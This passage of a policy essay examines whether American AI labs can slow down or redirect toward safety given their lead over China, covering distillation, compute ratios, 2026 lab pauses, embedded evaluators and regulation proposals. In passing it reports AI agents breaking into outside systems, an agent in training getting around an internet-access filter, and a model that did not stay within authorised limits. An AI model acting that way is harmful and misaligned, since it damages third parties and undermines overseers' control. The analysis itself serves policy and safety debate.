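Under the first assumption, Amodei is right, and the lead is gone once the delay is as long as the lead. But the last row of that column is hard to reconcile with IFP's estimate, because Chinese labs would be ahead while still gaining 6.5 months from copying American models weaker than their own. Under the second assumption, American labs could slow by as much as 13 months before China caught up. That is the lead they would have if nobody copied them, and about twice the lead Epoch measures.

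The truth is probably between the two columns. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to use up much of the lead but not all of it. Even so, 13 months would cover only the lower end of Amodei's "year or two" and leave no margin. Covering the rest would require Chinese cooperation or a larger compute advantage.

### If they hold finished models back

American labs could instead keep building at full speed and hold each finished model back for longer while they test it. Suppose they now release models immediately and then start holding each one for six months. The newest model that Chinese labs can copy would be six months older than before. How much this hurts them depends on how much of distillation's benefit comes from having the latest model:

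| Months of benefit Chinese labs lose | Gap to the best American model | Gap to the best released American model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

In every row the real lead is at least as long as before. In the last row, Chinese models would seem to have almost caught up, although neither side's progress had changed.

Limiting compute counts as pacing, but holding back finished models does not, because it doesn't change when American labs reach a given capability. Holding models back could still slow Chinese labs. It does not address the risks that arise inside a lab. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, and labs could keep using unreleased models to build their successors. American labs would also lose revenue, though a ChinaTalk writer doubts that all the lost business would go to Chinese competitors.

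### Where the estimate could fail

The 13-month figure depends more on the choice of compute ratio than on any later step. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at about five times China's. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis with a similar ratio, in which the United States controls 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fivefold advantage is worth about 7.5 months. Compute alone would then account for nearly all of the measured lead, leaving little for distillation to explain. But these national totals include chips that no frontier lab uses, so IFP's ratio may well suit the question better.

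Several writers think people exaggerate how much distillation matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, looked at what three Chinese labs had used Claude for and judged the effect very mixed. If these writers are right, Amodei's limit and the column in which Chinese labs keep their pace are the better guides.

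Chinese labs might also be making up for scarce chips with better methods. ChinaTalk's author doubts this explains much, citing Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that labs with little compute have no special advantage in finding efficient methods. They can't run as many experiments, and American labs can adopt whatever they publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

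Chinese-made chips are further from closing the gap than announcements suggest. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT would perform one quadrillion operations per second at a common level of precision, while Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's Rubin at 35 quadrillion on dense workloads, though the two figures may not use the same precision. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei chips, but American officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* does find that Chinese hardware is catching up in how fast chips exchange data. Each doubling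 of China's compute relative to America's would cut the 13-month American lead by 3.25 months.

Export controls, by contrast, extend the American lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that they have slowed China substantially, but that good Chinese models keep appearing because the controls affect the whole industry more than any single training run. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Renting chips was the largest way around the controls. In 2025, four engineers carried suitcases of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. If the new rental rules halved the compute available to Chinese labs, the American lead based on compute alone would grow from 13 to about 16 months.

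In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is plausible on IFP's numbers, which imply a 13-month lead without distillation. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as China has, or some new source of advantage.

Stopping distillation entirely looks difficult. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but expects attackers to find ways around them. In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its better-protected successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test did not cover the answers and actions that any customer can see, such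 as the steps a model takes when it edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer. A Chinese lab can train on those steps without the reasoning behind them. Resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill.

If the safeguards did work, American labs would lead by 13 months instead of 6.5, but each month they slowed would shorten the lead by a full month, because Chinese labs would no longer slow down with them. The longest possible slowdown would be 13 months, the same as when copying closes half the gap, but the lead would be twice as long at every point before then.

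Recursive self-improvement is the hardest objection to quantify. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. If progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lead contains twice as much progress, and a lead too small to matter today could become decisive. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that Chinese labs are copying American models just before AI-assisted research takes off. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped in its own training. But automated research also needs chips, so the country with more chips can run more of it. This favours the United States as long as American labs do such research. A rule against using AI for AI research would give up that advantage. Averages from 2023 to 2025 are weak evidence about such a period in either direction.

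### Whether any lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a longer lead would ever make Washington willing to slow down. On a visit there, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then feel more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei doesn't give one either, and wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

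Qian thinks people who see China behind on benchmarks look for some hidden strength that will soon put it ahead. She finds the usual candidates weak. China has many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does not help a lab that lacks chips. It also doesn't have much of an advantage in data, because both countries' labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

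Events in 2026 fit her account. In June, former White House AI czar David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Sacks took the new model as proof that the country couldn't risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, much the same conclusion he had reached when the lead seemed longer.

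It is reasonable, though, to want a margin when nobody knows exactly where a rival stands. If falling behind would be a disaster, overestimating the lead does far more harm than underestimating it. The gap Epoch measures has been as short as four months, so a cautious government might plan on four instead of the average of seven. It would still have a specific figure, which would let it slow by up to four months and which it could revise as measurements improve. Private tests and unreleased models suggest that its lead would often be longer than it assumed. Qian's criticism applies to people who ask for a longer lead without ever saying how long would be enough.

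The length of a slowdown also depends on what the lead is for. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once. The two aims are compatible if the extra lead is meant to be given up in a slowdown, but if officials come to treat it as something to protect, they have no reason to slow down at all.

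### What a larger safety share would use up

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that meeting safety advocates' concrete demands would take perhaps 1 or 2 percent of American labs' compute, compared with their tenfold compute advantage over China. If compute doubles every 3.25 months, losing 2 percent of it sets the labs back about three days.

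A large shift toward safety would delay progress more, and the length of the delay depends on where the compute comes from. If American labs raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent and shrank all other work in proportion, capability research would lose about a fifth of its compute and progress would slip by 1.1 months. If the whole increase came out of capability research, and that research takes half of all compute as Gan assumed, its share would fall from 50 to 30 percent and the delay would be 2.4 months. Taking the compute from customers would cause no direct delay. The shift would therefore use up at most a little over a third of a 6.5-month lead, or about half that amount if copying closes half the gap.

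This is the best available support for the premise that changing direction sets a competitor back less than slowing down does. It suggests that American labs could do far more safety research than they do now and remain competitive, even if China did nothing in return.

Chinese models would not necessarily become safer as a result. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. OpenAI gives the example of someone who distils a model's skill with software flaws and then uses the copy in attacks that the original would have refused to assist. Both organisations want distillation stopped, but the mechanism is plausible. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, so training on a model's answers doesn't copy them, and a lab can remove refusals from the data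 before training.

Safety methods can spread if American labs publish them, since Chinese researchers already read about American techniques. But Chinese labs have less reason to use these methods, because customers seldom reward protection against a rare catastrophe. If Chinese labs don't adopt them, a model with the same capability and weaker safeguards arrives about seven months after the American one, often free to download. During those months, American labs can use their own models to find and fix software flaws that the later model could exploit. These fixes protect people regardless of who built the model.

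## The record of the labs under competition

By the estimates above, a lab could put five times as much of its compute into safety and fall behind by no more than two or three months. The labs had good reasons to try something like this during 2026, and their conduct is the most direct evidence of what companies do when safety and speed conflict. But accidents, resignations and a stock-market listing came within a few months of one another, so most of what the labs did has several possible causes.

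### A promise to pause, for as long as Anthropic leads

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic then rewrote the policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic will now delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to an Axios passage reproduced in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*.

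In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes only as much care over safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. American labs are so close together that the leader may have too little margin for safety just when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

This is the clearest case of competition changing a lab's stated rules. It doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful in practice, because the company later delayed a training run for reasons it said were unrelated to any incident.

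### When labs held back

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Most of the restraint that year followed these disclosures.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

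The September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 19 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so at least some of the work had presumably restarted within eight weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV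 Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

On September 28 news broke that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Shelving a finished model costs revenue but doesn't by itself delay the next one, and a successor arrived about seven weeks later.

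Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31.

The November delay is the most interesting case because no accident prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he admitted that smaller research projects would continue and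 recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for capability research, though the model can still be used for safety, alignment and security work during that time.

Anthropic has held back finished models for longer. In October Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches). At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said Anthropic had also delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. But a lab can use an unreleased model in its own research, so these delays may have cost Anthropic sales without slowing its progress much.

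The summer pauses show that a visible accident can outweigh competition for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of how labs would respond to risks that nobody has seen yet, because a company whose software breaks into other people's systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and investigators, and would have reason to stop even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

### What continued

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay called for slower progress. Two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on November 9. Google had also released two models, Hydrogen and Neon, by mid-November.

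The labs' use of AI in their own research matters more than their releases. Anthropic has reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a good reason to look for outside evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not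 caused it. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

The models behind the acceleration had not been released. One finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, around the time Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

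A six-week delay counts as pacing, but it is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. METR's central estimate, based on benchmark scores, is that Anthropic has been advancing at 1.9 times its old rate. If the company kept that up for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still make as much progress as it used to make in about 20 months.

METR's findings do not prove a broken promise, because the acceleration began before the September essay. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. METR's measure may also exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. A better test of the essays will be whether the rate falls in 2027. METR saw no major bottleneck that would lower the rate in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that forecast.

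### Staff, compute and the missing safety share

The clearest sign of redirection is that Anthropic has moved dozens of staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. OpenAI made a comparable but temporary change. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

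Anthropic has also used AI to improve its security. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei says is typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. Claude is also helping to write replacements for software the company used to get from outside suppliers. This work is useful because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. But it also protects trade secrets, so a lab that cared only about staying ahead would do much of it anyway. Alignment research is a better test of a lab's priorities because less of the benefit goes to the company that pays for it.

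The number of people a lab employs on safety is a poor measure of the share of its resources that goes to safety. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, which could mean 5 percent or 40. His critics list $500 billion in compute deals among the company's commitments. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, 100 safety staff would cost $40 million a year. Even at ten times that salary, their annual cost would be less than a thousandth of the value of the compute deals.

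The comparison is rough because the deals probably cover several years and safety researchers use some of the compute. But just 5 percent of that compute for safety would be worth $25 billion, so whether Anthropic has redirected itself depends much more on where the chips go than on how many people change teams. Without the compute figure, outsiders can't tell whether those 100 people now have five times the resources or the same resources divided among more researchers.

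Under the test of whether a measure changes the date at which a lab reaches a given capability, these actions fall into the following classes:

| Action | Effect on the date | Effect on the work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | None directly | None directly | Neither, but it removes a promise to pace |
| OpenAI's August and September pauses | Weeks later | More security work | Pacing and redirecting |
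| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Little or none | Unclear | Neither, unless the successor fixed the fault |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Slightly later | Less risky training | Mostly redirecting |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Up to six weeks later, or more if extended | More safety and security work | Pacing and redirecting |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly later | New models do safety work first | Pacing and redirecting |
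| Staff moved to safety | Slightly later | More safety and security work | Mostly redirecting |

None of the measures that clearly changed what a lab worked on left its speed entirely alone.

### From three steps to five principles

Amodei used to think slowing down was pointless. In his September essay, he writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the obvious question was what anyone would do with the extra time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now calls current models a "gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He also fears that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

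The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from lab employees, and proposes three steps. First, labs would admit embedded evaluators to check that the labs keep their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as both sides could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Some of the coordination between companies would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably under competition law.

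In November he turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the new outline goes further. It has five principles:

1. Labs would assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
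2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a dangerous one.
3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. The law would impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period on much more capable new models. A regulator could lengthen it, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
5. The law would slow the frontier itself, either by limiting the compute that labs spend on capability or by blocking models that pass set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

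Amodei prefers the thresholds to a compute limit, which would let a lab that solved a safety problem go no faster than one that ignored it. Under the thresholds, labs could move ahead only by doing better safety work, so their desire to win would lead them to spend more on it. This would work only if the regulator could tell real safety from the appearance of it. Mowshowitz doubts that the risk assessments and tests in the first two principles would constrain labs, because a determined lab could meet the wording of either without serving its purpose.

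Altman and Brockman published a reply a few hours later, proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise over time. They reason that people might not understand even a perfectly aligned system well enough to control it. Developers would also have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each capability threshold. In Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), the two argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to less restrictive rivals. They say OpenAI now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

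One proposal is to set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. It may also miss what a model gains from later training as an agent, and agents caused most of the trouble in 2026.

The condition for passing the first threshold is more promising. Labs would have to show that people can monitor what a model is doing. Brockman warns that monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A rule that rewarded readable reasoning would therefore redirect labs in the strict sense, by steering them toward models that write out more of their reasoning.

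Both companies want proof of safety before capabilities advance, but only Amodei explains who would enforce this rule. Altman and Brockman do not describe a role for government or a penalty for companies that ignore the standards.

The White House Accord, signed on September 29, asks for less than either. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. It sets no limit on speed, and without one, audits of this kind do little in Gan's model. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, but an auditor who visits could learn much less than one who works in the building. A company might therefore honour the Accord without giving anyone the access Amodei has in mind.

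### Evaluators inside the building

On October 15, Anthropic carried out its September commitment by giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools like those its own risk teams use. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other outside reviewers have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

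Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

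Karpf objects on different grounds that bank supervisors have the force of law behind them. Without it, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the lab.

METR accepts no payment from labs and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although labs give it access and free use of their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money should help METR compete for staff, but it doesn't give METR any authority over Anthropic, which could still end the arrangement.

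The study of Anthropic's speed, which began before the embedded team arrived, gives some idea of what to expect. METR published a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for restraint, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Publishing the methods could indeed make the race more dangerous, but the cuts also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

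Embedded evaluators could much more reliably do the simpler job of verifying that a lab has delayed training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't check that the delay happened. METR's team could confirm both dates without revealing any research. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, prompt information of this kind lets each firm hold back as long as the other does.

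### Which practices spread

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make other labs adopt them. He does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. If he is right, rivals should copy a practice after Anthropic adopts it, and for reasons other than accidents at their own labs.

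Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators soon after Amodei published it, and by mid-November OpenAI had what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". But OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, and the blogger Alberto says Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic had just brought safety concerns into the mainstream. Those events explain why OpenAI wanted to do something, but Anthropic's example better explains why it chose this remedy. Anthropic's influence therefore seems real, though it depended on an accident to create the demand. Mowshowitz also thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

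Risk reports have also spread. Mowshowitz has learned a good deal from Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and occasionally from Google's, and he found some of this embarrassing for the labs. He expects xAI or Meta could easily meet a reporting requirement without revealing much. California's SB 53 requires some of what labs now publish, and they may publish that part because of the law. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and Calvin complains that this framework contains nothing binding on how the company uses models internally.

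Pauses did not spread from Anthropic to its rivals in the same way. OpenAI stopped training in August and September because of its own agents, before Anthropic delayed its run. When Anthropic announced the November delay, OpenAI answered with proposals for the whole industry. There are too few cases to conclude much, but what other labs copied from Anthropic barely slowed them down, as one would expect if changing direction puts a competitor at less of a disadvantage than slowing down.

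It is hard to find evidence that customers prompted any of these changes. It is also hard to tell how investors viewed the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it was announced, but the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

Staff seem to matter more. Amodei's best evidence is the recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. Departures are a signal too. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Coxon left Anthropic, the company that relies most on a reputation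 for safety, so that reputation does not protect it from departures.

Amodei acknowledges a drawback to the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. After the White House Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". In a footnote to his November essay, however, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could fall behind a little without losing all its influence, which weakens the case for making its pledge to pause depend on a significant lead.

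### The charge of self-interest

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Under them, the government would require every lab to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. David Sacks had made a harsher version of the charge in 2025, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to write rules that would hold back its competitors.

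In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which gave critics new material. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, and in November Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed. He also said that obeying them should not protect companies from lawsuits. These positions were a real change from the leaked text, though they came after the criticism.

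The timing of the announcement also makes people suspicious. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, after raising about $81 billion, and 11 days later announced the delay as an example of leadership. Tech Trenches found that the company had already disclosed it as a business risk in its October 26 prospectus, where it told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month".

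Amodei replies by listing decisions that cost the company something, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological information aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and does not consider any of them a scheme, although he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Alberto notes that Amodei was asking for regulation long before he had the power to shape it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the theory of regulatory capture for another reason. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry.

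The prospectus also gives some support to Amodei's side. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. It would have had less reason to include that warning if it expected safety to pay for itself.

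## The record of Washington and Beijing

The limits on speed that Amodei proposed in November would bind every American lab, so the government would have to impose them. During 2026 the Trump administration was unwilling to do so, and it often gave China as the reason. Yet American and Chinese officials have changed what companies build and sell by other means, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents.

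### What each government says it is racing for

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Most of the plan is about developing AI faster and spreading it more widely, through fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American chips and models to allies. But it also calls for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The administration therefore accepted some redirection from the start, as long as it didn't slow AI development.

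President Trump has been blunter. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he repeated his line that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI of every kind. His aim is hard to pin down because the name covers both customer-service chatbots and a system that surpasses every human scientist, and a country could lead the world in chatbots without ever building such a system.

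China's best-known AI programme has targets for how widely AI is used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines call for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets with models that trail the American frontier by seven months.

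People who think Beijing wants wide industrial use of AI rather than superintelligence rely heavily on this programme, but there is also evidence against their view. A 2017 state plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, told officials to take the development of general AI seriously. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. The public record is consistent with a state that mainly wants AI to be widely used and several companies that are aiming for general intelligence or superintelligence. It can't show what the state would do if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and that the Americans were about to get it.

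A government's priorities affect what kind of bargain is possible. One that cares most about adoption gives up relatively little by accepting a limit on frontier AI. But chip controls hurt it badly, because running AI for a billion people takes many chips.

### The China argument against limits

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. He added that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports both remarks, citing Reuters. Amodei's essay had proposed slower progress within the limits of the American lead, not a moratorium. A politician who treats every limit on speed as a moratorium avoids having to consider how many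 months of delay the American lead would allow.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in talks with China, has put the responsibility on the labs. On September 21 he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that labs can slow down whenever they like, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Labs can do so, but in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds them all.

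By November Bessent was presenting American speed as protection. He told CNBC that any AI attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. His claim about attacks is wrong as stated, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. His argument about defence is better, because a lead does give American labs time to fix software flaws. But that takes only some lead and some effort spent on defence, which labs can manage without going as fast as possible.

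The administration also has reasons for resisting limits that do not depend on competition with China. Trump said in November that he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects to global governance of AI in principle and rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

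The China argument may weaken when officials feel safe. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI. After the November meeting, Trump said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This is only slight evidence against Qian's suspicion that no lead would ever be long enough for Washington, because talking about regulation is much easier than slowing down.

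### How Chinese state media read the slowdown debate

Experts quoted in Qi's article say that the call to slow down and the refusal to slow down both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really hold back, because they all "want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, of a research academy attached to China's Commerce Ministry, sees zero-sum thinking in Americans, who he says assume that others would do to them what they would do to others. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to the debate by condemning fear-mongering and "vicious competition".

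Ma was partly wrong, since OpenAI had already paused some training in August and Anthropic later delayed a run. But the charge of containment has a basis in Amodei's essay, which asks for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation alongside slower progress. A Chinese official could reasonably see an offer to slow down as a plan for winning if it comes with measures to slow China more. To get China to join a slowdown, Washington might have to relax some of those controls, which would shorten the lead that Amodei wants democracies to draw on.

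An English-language article in a state newspaper shows what the party wants foreigners to read, and officials may think something else in private. Xi took a milder line in November, when he called for the two countries to communicate more about AI's safety risks.

### Where governments have steered anyway

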